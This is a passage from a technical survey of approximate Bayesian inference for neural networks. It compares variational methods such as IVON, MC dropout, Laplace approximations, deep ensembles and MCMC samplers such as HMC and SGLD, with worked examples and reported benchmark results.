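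On MNIST, with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, this method had a test error of 1.32%, against 1.36% for dropout (a standard way to prevent overfitting, described below) and 1.88% for plain SGD. That result needed a prior that mixed a narrow and a wide Gaussian; with an ordinary Gaussian prior the error was 2.04%, worse than SGD. The fitted variances were still informative, since removing the 95% of weights with the smallest ratio of mean to standard deviation raised one network's error only from 1.24% to 1.29%. Each iteration took about twice as long as with dropout.

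The method did not scale well. Farquhar attributes part of the problem to the fact that nearly all draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie far from its mean. The gradients computed at those draws are very noisy, and Farquhar reduces the noise by replacing the Gaussian with a distribution whose draws stay closer to the mean.

### A variational method that runs like Adam

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, took a different route with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It stores a mean $m$ and a curvature estimate $h$ for every weight, and derives the standard deviation from the curvature:

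$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda (h + \delta)}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the weight decay. With 1.2 million examples and $h + \delta = 0.01$, a weight has a standard deviation of about 0.009. Each training step draws $w = m + \sigma\varepsilon$, computes the gradient $\hat g$ at that point, and then updates

$$\hat h = \hat g\, \frac{w - m}{\sigma^2}, \qquad m \leftarrow m - \alpha\, \frac{g + \delta m}{h + \delta}$$

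where $\alpha$ is the step size and $g$ and $h$ are running averages of $\hat g$ and $\hat h$. A small extra term keeps $h + \delta$ positive.

The formula for $\hat h$ estimates the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss near $m$ has slope $a$ and curvature $c$, so the gradient at $w$ is $a + c(w - m)$. When this gradient is multiplied by $(w-m)/\sigma^2$, the $a$ term averages to zero over many draws and the $c$ term averages to $c$. The estimate takes one multiplication per weight.

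Adam, the standard optimiser, also divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) compares the two algorithms line by line, and they differ only in the random draw, the curvature estimate and the missing square root. Their running times are therefore nearly the same.

Shen and colleagues trained language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch. The largest, with 773 million weights, reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text, lower being better) of 12.6, against 13.0 for AdamW, a common version of Adam. For image classification they tested a 26-million-weight network on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes:

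| Training method and prediction | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, single network | 75.2% | 0.066 |
| SGD, single network | 76.6% | 0.038 |
| IVON, single network at the mean $m$ | 77.3% | 0.035 |
| IVON, average over 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.022 |

IVON achieved most of its accuracy gain over SGD without averaging predictions over sampled weights. Shen and colleagues suspect that training with noisy weights leads the network to flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Averaging mattered more for calibration, cutting the expected calibration error from 0.150 to 0.019 with a smaller network on a reduced version of ImageNet. These results support the view that a low-compute Gaussian is useful, but only part of IVON's benefit comes from the Bayesian model average.

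### Dropout read as inference

Dropout sets each hidden unit to zero with some probability, independently for each training example, and practitioners used it to prevent overfitting long before anyone gave it a Bayesian meaning. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, pointed out that removing a unit is the same as setting a column of a weight matrix to zero. Dropout therefore defines a distribution over weights:

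$$W_i = M_i \cdot \text{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

$M_i$ is the matrix that training adjusts, and $p_i$ is the probability of keeping a unit. When Gal and Ghahramani used this distribution in the ELBO, a single random mask per example gave an unbiased estimate of the expected log-likelihood, and the penalty for diverging from the prior became approximately a weight-decay term. The result is the usual objective for training with dropout and weight decay.

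A network trained with dropout can give uncertainty estimates without retraining. In Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, the user leaves dropout on at prediction time, runs the input through the network many times, and takes the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty. The runs can happen in parallel, so prediction need not take longer. Gal and Ghahramani tested this on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, using networks to extrapolate well beyond the data. Ordinary dropout confidently predicted an absurd value, and MC dropout also predicted an absurd value but with a wide band of uncertainty.

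A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, but dropout does not ensure this. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that duplicating every example in the data set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The paper calls its lemma somewhat contrived, but a model with one weight shows the same underlying problem. In the model $y = Mzx$, $M$ is the weight, and $z$ is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. If the true slope is 1 and there is plenty of data, the squared error averaged over $z$ is lowest at $M = 1$. The predicted slope is then 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.3 whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. The exact posterior's standard deviation would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

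One remedy is to learn the dropout rate. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) observes that, at a fixed rate, larger weights produce more output variance, and a network can't shrink its weights to zero and still fit the data. The method replaces dropout's on-off variable with a continuous approximation so that training can adjust the rate, as *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) describes.

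In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues also object to the shape of the distribution. Their version of dropout drops individual weights, so with ten weights it can produce only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ settings. In their regression example none of these was the true one, so the true model had a probability of exactly zero under dropout. The dropout distribution has many peaks even when the posterior has one, and which weights are zero determines where the peaks are. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that dropout amounts to a point estimate in a different model, whose prior favours weights of zero.

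Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested MC dropout on a wavy curve with a gap in the training data. They compared it with a Gaussian process and with a small network whose weights they sampled from the posterior. With 15, 50 and 150 data points, both reference methods became less certain in the gap and beyond the edges of the data, while MC dropout's uncertainty band had nearly the same width everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts widened the band in those regions, but required training several networks. The networks had two layers of 32 units, far smaller than the ones Gal and Ghahramani used, and Djupskås and colleagues say further experiments are needed before anyone rejects MC dropout outright.

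### A Gaussian around the trained network

The Laplace approximation also starts from a network that someone has already trained. At the MAP estimate $\hat w$, the log posterior has no slope, so its second-order expansion contains only a constant and a quadratic term:

$$\ln p(w \mid D) \approx \ln p(\hat w \mid D) - \tfrac{1}{2} (w - \hat w)^\top H (w - \hat w)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. Exponentiating this expression gives a Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, which is wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it curves sharply.

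The obstacle is the size of $H$. Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, note that the direct computation grows quadratically with the number of weights, so a million weights would need a trillion entries. The Hessian can also have negative curvature where training stopped short of a minimum, and then it does not define a Gaussian. The usual substitute is the Gauss–Newton matrix:

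$$H \approx \sum_i J_i^\top \Lambda_i J_i + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} I$$

Here $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs for example $i$ with respect to the weights, $\Lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the prior variance. For the usual losses, this matrix is always positive definite.

The Gauss–Newton matrix is still as large as the Hessian, so users keep only part of it. Some keep the diagonal, which again treats the weights as independent, and some treat only the last layer as uncertain. Kronecker-factored curvature is a compromise that keeps one block per layer and approximates it as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries and the two factors have a million each.

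The quadratic expansion is accurate only near $\hat w$, and draws from the Gaussian may land where the real network's loss is high. The linearised Laplace approximation avoids this by replacing the network with a function that is linear in its weights:

$$f(x, w) \approx f(x, \hat w) + J(x)(w - \hat w)$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact curvature for this linear model. The output is Gaussian with mean $f(x, \hat w)$ and variance $J(x) H^{-1} J(x)^\top$. For a single weight with curvature 25 and an output derivative of 3, the variance is 9/25 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6. At an input where the derivative is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.02. The mean is still the trained network's output, so the method changes the network's confidence far more than its accuracy.

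Rodemann and colleagues go further and skip the distribution over weights. They add the model's own prediction to the training data and measure how much the likelihood, prior and curvature terms change. In their regression experiments, this method gave better-calibrated predictions than classical Laplace approximations.

### Deep ensembles and the argument over their name

Deep ensembles do not fit a density, and an ensemble of five networks needs five times as much storage as one network and five times as much compute to train and run. Wilson and Izmailov argued for calling ensembles Bayesian because varied functions matter more than faithful samples from the posterior. A stricter test is whether an ensemble would converge to the posterior with unlimited members.

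Training more networks doesn't make an ensemble match the posterior if each network simply follows the gradient of the log posterior uphill. Each one climbs to a nearby peak and stops, so the share of networks at each peak equals the share of random starts that lead there. If 70% of starts lead to a narrow peak that holds 20% of the posterior probability, the ensemble gives that peak a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.2. The networks also end up at the peak itself instead of spreading around it.

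Repulsive ensembles repair this by making the networks push one another apart. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the update for network $i$ as

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta \left[ \nabla \ln p(w_i \mid D) - \nabla \ln \rho(w_i) \right]$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the ensemble's own members. The second term moves a network away from places where others already are. The updates stop when the two gradients are equal everywhere, which means that $\rho$ has become proportional to the posterior. D'Angelo and Fortuin, who proposed this form in 2021, titled their paper *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*. In practice the algorithm has to estimate $\rho$ from a handful of networks in a space with millions of dimensions, so the guarantee is remote from what anyone runs. Another version applies the repulsion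 to the networks' outputs, because two networks with very different weights may compute the same function.

The practical case for ensembles is stronger than the theoretical one. Shen and colleagues compared the methods in this section on CIFAR-10, using a small residual network:

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, single network | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
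| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Laplace, last layer, linearised | 91.5% | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| MC dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of five SGD networks | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON runs combined | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

MC dropout was as well calibrated as IVON here, despite objections to treating it as Bayesian inference. This shows that good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence of a good posterior. The two methods that train several networks had the best accuracy and log-likelihood.

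Cheng and colleagues found that two variational methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, were consistently the weakest on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, even after tuning the posterior temperature. Repulsive ensembles and related methods often matched or beat a single SGD network. The linearised Laplace approximation did well on log-likelihood but badly on calibration. Cheng and colleagues searched only a small grid of training settings and selected by accuracy, so IVON may have been poorly tuned. The disagreement with more favourable results suggests that IVON's advantage depends on careful tuning.

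Neither comparison measured distance from the true posterior. A 2021 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested this by scoring methods on how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which had taken hundreds of specialised chips to compute. Shen and colleagues report that an earlier version of IVON won both tracks using a mixture of Gaussians from separate training runs, which combines variational inference with ensembling.

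### What the independence assumption costs

Two weights are enough to show what a mean-field fit loses. Suppose the exact posterior is Gaussian, each weight has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For a Gaussian posterior with covariance $\Sigma$, the part of the KL divergence that depends on the fitted variances $d_1$ and $d_2$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \left[ d_j\, (\Sigma^{-1})_{jj} - \ln d_j \right]$$

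Setting the derivative to zero gives $d_j = 1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}$. For two weights with unit variance and correlation $r$ this is $1 - r^2$, so here each fitted variance is 0.19. This is the variance of one weight when the other is fixed. The mean-field fit leaves out the larger changes that the weights can make only together.

The effect on a prediction depends on how it combines the weights:

| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
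|---|---|---|
| Either weight alone | 1 | 0.19 |
| Sum of the weights | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Difference of the weights | 0.2 | 0.38 |

In a linear model $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the prediction at input (1, 1) depends on the sum of the weights, and the prediction at (1, −1) depends on their difference. The fit makes the sum look ten times more certain than it is and the difference nearly twice as uncertain. Such a posterior arises when the training inputs lie along the line $x_1 = -x_2$, because these data constrain the difference and leave the sum to the prior. The fit is therefore overconfident far from the training data, as textbooks warn, but underconfident on inputs that resemble them.

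Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that this pattern is general in Bayesian linear regression. They assume that the noise level is known and that every weight has the same prior variance $1/\alpha$. Let $S$ be the covariance of the mean-field fit, $P$ the number of weights, $N$ the number of examples and $\sigma^2$ here the noise variance. Averaged over the training inputs, the two predictive variances are

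$$\text{exact: } \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(P - \alpha\, \text{Tr}\, \Sigma\right), \qquad \text{mean-field: } \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(P - \alpha\, \text{Tr}\, S\right)$$

The trace Tr is the sum of the individual weights' variances, and the mean-field fit never gives a larger total than the exact posterior. A smaller total makes the mean-field expression larger, so by understating the uncertainty of the weights, the fit overstates the uncertainty of predictions on the training inputs. In the two-weight example, with a prior variance of 1.9, the bracket is 0.95 for the exact posterior and 1.8 for the mean-field fit.

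The two errors are linked because the ratios of mean-field to exact predictive variance along the principal directions of the posterior always average 1. In the example, the ratio is 0.1 for the sum and 1.9 for the difference. With many weights, small ratios in many directions have to be balanced by very large ratios in the few directions in which the data lie.

Odgers and colleagues push this to an extreme by placing all the training inputs along one diagonal line in $P$ dimensions. Each fitted variance is then

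$$d = \left[ \frac{1}{P\, \delta} + \frac{(P-1)\,\alpha}{P} \right]^{-1}$$

where $\delta$ is the exact variance along the line. With a prior variance of 1 and $\delta = 0.01$, the fitted variance is 0.02 for two weights and 0.91 for 1,024 weights, so the fit with 1,024 weights has learned almost nothing about the one direction that the data determine. This holds if $\delta$ stays the same as $P$ grows. If the inputs also grow longer with $P$, then $\delta$ shrinks and the fit does not return all the way to the prior.

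In simulations of this setting with 10,000 repetitions and 1,024 weights, averaging over the badly shaped mean-field distribution gave far worse predictions than the single MAP estimate on test inputs like the training data. Shrinking all the fitted variances by a common factor, which is what a cold posterior temperature does here, brought the predictions back in line with the exact ones. For inputs at right angles to the data, no shrinking was needed, and with two weights the variances had to grow.

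Two further experiments used models that are linear in their weights but fit curves by adding up bell-shaped functions of the input. On a simple one-dimensional curve, the mean-field fit with 16 such functions was close to the exact posterior. With 1,024 functions its uncertainty band was far too wide, although the exact band had hardly changed. On real regression data sets with 500 functions, Odgers and colleagues looked for the factor that best matched the mean-field predictions to the exact ones, using several measures of distance and 15 random splits of the data. The best factor was below 1 on inputs like the training data, but it was always higher, and often above 1, on inputs held out from one end of a feature's range.

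The evidence is weaker for actual neural networks. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks with IVON on a one-dimensional wave, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider uncertainty bands than the one with 16. They did not compute the exact posterior for either network, so the experiment is consistent with the theory but does not confirm it.

### Shallow networks, wide networks and the reply from depth

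Foong and colleagues showed in 2019 that mean-field neural networks, which treat all the weights as independent, understate the variance at certain inputs outside the training data, notably in a gap between two clusters. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, independent weights make the hidden units' contributions independent too, so the variance of the output is the sum of their variances. Suppose the data sit at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. At $x = 0$, the input to each unit has a mean no higher than at one of the two ends and a variance no larger than at either. A unit's contribution varies more when its input has a higher mean or a higher variance, so its variance at 0 can't exceed the sum of its variances at the two ends. Adding up the units gives the same bound for the whole network. If the variance is 0.01 at each cluster, it is at most 0.02 in the middle of the gap, however wide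 the layer.

Coker and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, showed that the predictions of certain mean-field networks return to the prior as the layers widen. The ELBO suggests why. Leaving $q$ equal to the prior is always allowed, so the best $q$ never pays a KL penalty larger than the resulting gain in expected log-likelihood. That gain has a ceiling $C$ that does not grow with the width. With $N$ hidden units, outgoing weights $v_j$ and independent weights throughout, the average output is

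$$\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_q[v_j]\; \mathbb{E}_q[\phi(h_j(x))]$$

If $\phi$ is an odd function such as tanh, both factors in each term are zero under the prior, and moving them away from zero adds to the penalty. The sum is therefore at most a constant times $C$, so it goes to zero when divided by $\sqrt N$ as $N$ grows. A distribution that allows correlations can avoid this by giving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights a correlation of about $1/\sqrt N$, which adds little to the total penalty and shifts the output by an amount that doesn't vanish.

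The argument has little bearing on networks trained on large data sets, because $C$ grows with the number of examples. On ImageNet, a random network's loss is about 7 nats per image, so $C$ is around 8 million, too large for any realistic width to overcome. This may be why Shen and colleagues' networks learned well.

Farquhar replies that such results come from judging the distribution over weights without considering what the network does with it. The network multiplies weights from successive layers, and the products are not independent even when the weights are. For example, the small linear network $y = v(u_1 x_1 + u_2 x_2)$ has effective weights $vu_1$ and $vu_2$. If $v$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent, $v$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the effective weights have a correlation of 0.95. Farquhar states that, under mild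 assumptions, a mean-field network with three sufficiently wide layers can express arbitrary predictive distributions. Farquhar concludes that, for prediction, a simple distribution in a deep network is often a better use of computing power than an elaborate one in a shallow network.

Le Folgoc and colleagues tried a compromise between full independence and full covariance, fitting Gaussians whose covariance is a diagonal matrix plus a few shared directions. In a ten-weight regression, the KL divergence from the exact posterior was 3.2 for mean-field, 1.7 with one shared direction, 4.2 with four and 0.8 with ten. They judged all of these fits similar, but the increase from one direction to four suggests that a more flexible family is also harder to fit.

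Farquhar's theorem concerns what networks with independent weights can express, but maximising the ELBO is not guaranteed to find the weight distribution that expresses it. Farquhar also accepts that the weight distribution itself matters when it is reused for a new task, as in transfer learning and continual learning. In Farquhar's example of a gap between clusters, a one-layer mean-field network showed little extra uncertainty in the gap, while a three-layer network showed a substantial amount, though still less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

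## The view that the posterior has to be sampled

If the posterior isn't Gaussian, a Gaussian approximation will have some error that extra computing time can't remove. Sampling methods instead draw weight settings from the posterior without assuming its shape, so the samples can show correlated weights, curved ridges or several peaks. Neal (1992) made this case against the Gaussian approximations of the time in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, arguing that a sampler can get arbitrarily close to the true predictive distribution. The standing objection has been that sampling takes too much computation, but Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* that this objection is out of date.

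### Random walks and why they are slow

These samplers build a Markov chain, a sequence of weight settings in which each depends only on the one before. The Metropolis algorithm of 1953 proposes a random move from the current setting $w$ to a new one $w'$ and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(w' \mid D)}{p(w \mid D)}\right)$$

After a rejection, the chain stays where it is and counts the current setting again. As before, the evidence cancels from the ratio.

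Suppose networks A, B and C have posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the algorithm proposes one of the other two networks at random. A chain at A proposes B with probability ½ and accepts with probability 0.5, so it moves to B with probability 0.25. A chain at B proposes A with probability ½ and always accepts, so it moves to A with probability 0.5. If the chain spends half its time at A and a quarter at each of B and C, moves from A to B and from B to A each happen 12.5% of the time. Moves between the other pairs balance too, so these shares stay constant, and the chain approaches them in the long run wherever it starts.

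Random-walk sampling works badly with a million weights. Almost any sizeable random move lowers the posterior density enormously, so the moves have to be tiny, and tiny moves in random directions mostly cancel out. A random walk takes about 10,000 steps to get as far as 100 steps in one direction would.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) keeps the chain moving in one direction for a long time. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface. The height of the surface at $w$ is $U(w) = -\ln p(D \mid w) - \ln p(w)$, which is the penalised loss of ordinary training. The puck also has a momentum $m$, with one number per weight, and its total energy is

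$$H(w, m) = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|m\|^2$$

The density $e^{-H}$ is the posterior times a standard Gaussian for the momentum. Anyone who samples $w$ and $m$ together from it and discards $m$ is left with samples from the posterior. Each round of HMC has three steps:

1. Draw a fresh momentum $m$ from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the puck's motion with $L$ "leapfrog" steps of size $\Delta$, each of which updates

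$$m \leftarrow m - \tfrac{\Delta}{2} \nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \Delta\, m, \qquad m \leftarrow m - \tfrac{\Delta}{2} \nabla U(w)$$

3. Accept the final $w$ with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise return to the starting $w$ and count it again.

Exact motion would conserve the energy, so the test in step 3 would always accept. The leapfrog steps are only approximate, and the test corrects for their error. Suppose the posterior of a single weight is a standard Gaussian, so that $U = w^2/2$, and the puck starts at $w = 0$ with $m = 1$ and energy 0.5. One leapfrog step of size 0.3 takes it to $w = 0.3$ and $m = 0.955$, where the energy is 0.501 and the acceptance probability is 99.9%. A step of size 1.5 takes it to $w = 1.5$ and $m = -0.125$, where the energy is 1.13 and the acceptance probability is 53%.

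The total length of the simulated path, $\tau = L\Delta$, matters as much as the step size. In the one-weight example the exact path is

$$w(\tau) = w_0 \cos \tau + m_0 \sin \tau$$

At $\tau = \pi/2$ the new weight equals $m_0$, a random draw independent of the starting weight. A much shorter path ends close to where it began, so the chain becomes a random walk again. A longer path turns back. The puck is at $-w_0$ when $\tau = \pi$ and returns to its starting point at $\tau = 2\pi$, after four times the computation needed to reach $\pi/2$. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) notes that most probabilistic programming libraries avoid the problem by default with the No-U-Turn Sampler, which chooses the number of steps automatically.

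Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used HMC to sample the posterior of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They set the path length to $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation, reasoning that the data barely constrain most weights in a large network, so the prior determines the posterior's scale. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps, and each step needed a gradient over all 40,960 training images. One sample took about an hour on 512 specialised chips. They ran three chains of 290 samples, discarding the first 50 of each, which took about 61 million passes through the data in total, compared with 500 for an SGD run.

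Larger steps would have needed less computation, but they lowered the acceptance rate. In a shorter test it was 72% at the step size above, 46% at five times that size, 22% at ten times and 12.5% at fifty times. Izmailov and colleagues present HMC as a tool for studying the posterior, not as a practical method.

### Do the chains agree?

A chain samples the posterior exactly only in the limit of infinite length, so users need a sign that a finite run has gone on long enough. The usual one is R-hat, which compares several chains with different starting points. Choose any number that depends on the weights, such as one weight or one predicted probability. With $M$ chains of $N$ samples, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $V$ the variance of the chains' means. Then

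$$\hat R = \frac{M+1}{M} \cdot \frac{\frac{N-1}{N} W + V}{W} - \frac{N-1}{MN}$$

If all the chains sample the same distribution, their means nearly coincide and $\hat R$ is close to 1. For two chains of 1,000 samples, each with a variance of 1, $\hat R$ is 1.03 if their means are −0.1 and 0.1, and 4.0 if their means are −1 and 1.

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for their chains' predicted probabilities on test data and for the individual weights. For the predicted probabilities, it was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, where a different network classified film reviews as positive or negative. R-hat was also small for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights.

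Both results can hold at once because different weights can give the same function. Consider the network $f(x) = v \tanh(ux)$. The settings $u = 2, v = 1$ and $u = -2, v = -1$ give identical outputs, since tanh changes sign with its input. Suppose one chain stays near the first setting and another near the second, and $v$ has a variance of 0.01 within each chain. R-hat for $v$ is then about 300, while R-hat for the output is 1. Each chain misses half of the posterior, but sampling the other half would not change its predictions.

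Agreement in predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because R-hat detects only differences between chains. It can be close to 1 even if every chain misses the same region and the networks there behave differently. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that such a region could hold most of the posterior probability. Sommer and Rügamer consider R-hat on the weights uninformative for neural networks. They add that diagnostics based on predictions can look good when chains are misleadingly similar, and they call for better diagnostics.

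### Replacing the full gradient with a noisy one

Most of HMC's cost comes from computing gradients over the whole data set. A single leapfrog step of size $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ amounts to a gradient step plus Gaussian noise of variance $\epsilon$. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, took this update, estimated the gradient from a random batch of $n$ examples out of $N$, and dropped the acceptance test:

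$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\nabla \ln p(w) + \frac{N}{n} \sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\right) + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon)$$

Without the noise $\eta$, this is SGD, which moves towards a peak of the posterior. The gradient pulls the weights towards the peak and the noise pushes them away, so the variance of the noise has to match the step size for the two to balance at the width of the posterior. A different line of work also uses this algorithm, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), as a local probe of a single trained network.

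SGLD has two sources of bias. Discretisation error comes from taking finite steps without an acceptance test, and batch noise adds randomness that the balance does not allow for. For a single weight whose posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1, the variance of the samples has an exact formula. Batches containing a hundredth of the data give the gradient a noise variance of about 100, and the results are:

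| Step size $\epsilon$ | Sample variance, full gradient | Sample variance, batch gradient | Steps for the correlation with the start to fall to 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 3.59 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1.003 | 1.25 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 1.0003 | 1.03 | 2,000 |

Smaller steps reduce both biases, though the bias from batch noise is much larger here. They also slow the chain down. At the smallest step size in the table, 2,000 steps are 20 passes through the data. The narrowest direction of the posterior limits the step size, and a direction ten times as wide takes a hundred times as many steps to explore, or 2,000 passes. Welling and Teh did not prove a guarantee on the method's speed, and they acknowledged that it does not solve every problem. They proposed either shrinking the step size towards zero, which removes the bias in the limit, or holding it constant once it is small enough, which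 leaves a little bias.

Momentum would help the chain explore more of the posterior, but Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, found that simply using batch gradients in HMC can give arbitrarily bad results. Their method, SGHMC, adds a friction term that removes the energy added by noise in the batch gradients.

### Many short chains from trained networks

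A sampler that starts from random weights spends much of its time just getting to weights that fit the data. Ordinary training does this quickly, so the current recipe combines the two:

1. Train several networks from different random starts, as for a deep ensemble.
2. Start a sampler at each trained network and run it briefly, saving weight settings along the way.
3. Average the predictions of all the saved settings from all the chains.

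Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, show that posterior sampling is close to existing practice. Without their injected noise, SGLD and SGHMC become versions of SGD, so a deep ensemble is equivalent to running parallel chains of these samplers with the noise turned off. On a toy posterior with two peaks, their ensemble found both peaks but had no spread around them. A single long chain explored one peak well but rarely crossed to the other, while parallel chains covered both. When they sampled the last attention layer of the language model Llama 3, parallel chains improved the estimates of epistemic uncertainty but a single chain did not. They suspect that the single chain never left one peak.

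Much of the recent progress is in the samplers for step 2. HMC draws a new momentum each round, so its energy changes from round to round. A microcanonical sampler keeps the total energy fixed, with an energy function chosen so that the positions still follow the posterior. With $d$ weights and a direction of travel $u$ of length 1, the motion is

$$dw = u\, dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\left(\frac{\nabla \ln p(w \mid D)}{d-1}\, dt + \eta\, dB\right)$$

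where $dB$ is random noise and $\eta$ here is its strength. The factor $I - uu^\top$ removes any push along the current direction, so the gradient and the noise can turn the path but never change its speed. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) combined this sampler with trained starting points and reported speedups of up to ten times over the No-U-Turn Sampler, with predictions at least as good. It still needed gradients over the full data set.

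Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, removed that requirement. In the exact dynamics, noise of any strength leaves the posterior unchanged if it is equally strong in all directions, so batch noise of this kind could replace the injected noise. Real batch noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, and they proved that this shifts the distribution away from the posterior. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very unequal widths, their measure of squared bias rose from 0.003 with even noise to 0.245 with uneven noise. Rescaling each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise reduced this to 0.038.

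That fix was not enough for larger networks, where the paths ran off into regions of very low likelihood. The full method, pSMILE, monitors how much the energy changes at each step, since exact motion would not change it. If the change is larger than about 98% of recent ones, the sampler goes back to its previous position and sets the momentum to zero. It also shrinks or enlarges the step size by 2% when the energy changes are unusually large or small. Sommer and colleagues describe this as a computationally light replacement for the acceptance test, but unlike that test, it prevents breakdowns without correcting the distribution. They accept that some bias remains.

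On three small regression problems, the rescaled sampler without energy monitoring nearly matched the full-gradient version for the same number of passes through the data. The gap was clearest on a data set about the energy use of buildings, where the rescaled sampler's log-likelihood was 2.02 and the full-gradient version's was 2.20.

### The case that sampling is now affordable

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling a chain from a good starting point takes about as long as training the network to reach that point, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long as training. By that estimate, ten sampled chains need about twice as much computation as a deep ensemble of ten networks and 20 times as much as one network, although the chains can run in parallel. On a small regression problem, using a network with only three hidden layers of 16 units, an ensemble needed 35 networks and more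 time to match a single chain of 1,000 samples.

They also defend leaving out the acceptance test. A finite run has errors from its starting point, from having too few samples and from discretisation. In high dimensions the test rejects so many proposals that it adds more sampling error than it removes discretisation error. With small enough steps, they say, discretisation error is the smallest of the three. The HMC runs on CIFAR-10 partly support this. Izmailov and colleagues skipped the test in their step-size experiment, and the log-likelihood of the averaged predictions was −0.331 at the smallest step, −0.341 at five and ten times that size, and −0.895 at fifty times. Moderate discretisation errors did little harm to the predictions and large ones did a lot, but the experiment doesn't show how far the samples were from the posterior.

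The samples are also hard to use, because each one is a complete copy of the network. For a network with 11 million weights, 1,000 samples take up about 45 gigabytes, and each prediction requires running the network 1,000 times. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that current sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long to make predictions as a single network, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. The usual remedy is thinning, which keeps only every tenth or hundredth sample. They would rather save every sample to disk and then distil the collection, by choosing or constructing a small weighted set of networks that predicts almost as well. They present distillation as a research programme, not a solved problem.

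### What short chains leave out

The size of the networks is one limit on the evidence. Sampling beats a standard alternative in most of the examples that Sommer and Rügamer collect, but these networks have 11, 22 and 73 million weights, except in the Llama 3 experiment, which sampled 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights and left the rest fixed. Every experiment sampled fewer weights than there are in the largest language model trained with IVON. For the largest models, Sommer and Rügamer recommend sampling only a small part of the network. They reply to worries about storage that any organisation able to train such a model can afford to keep several copies.

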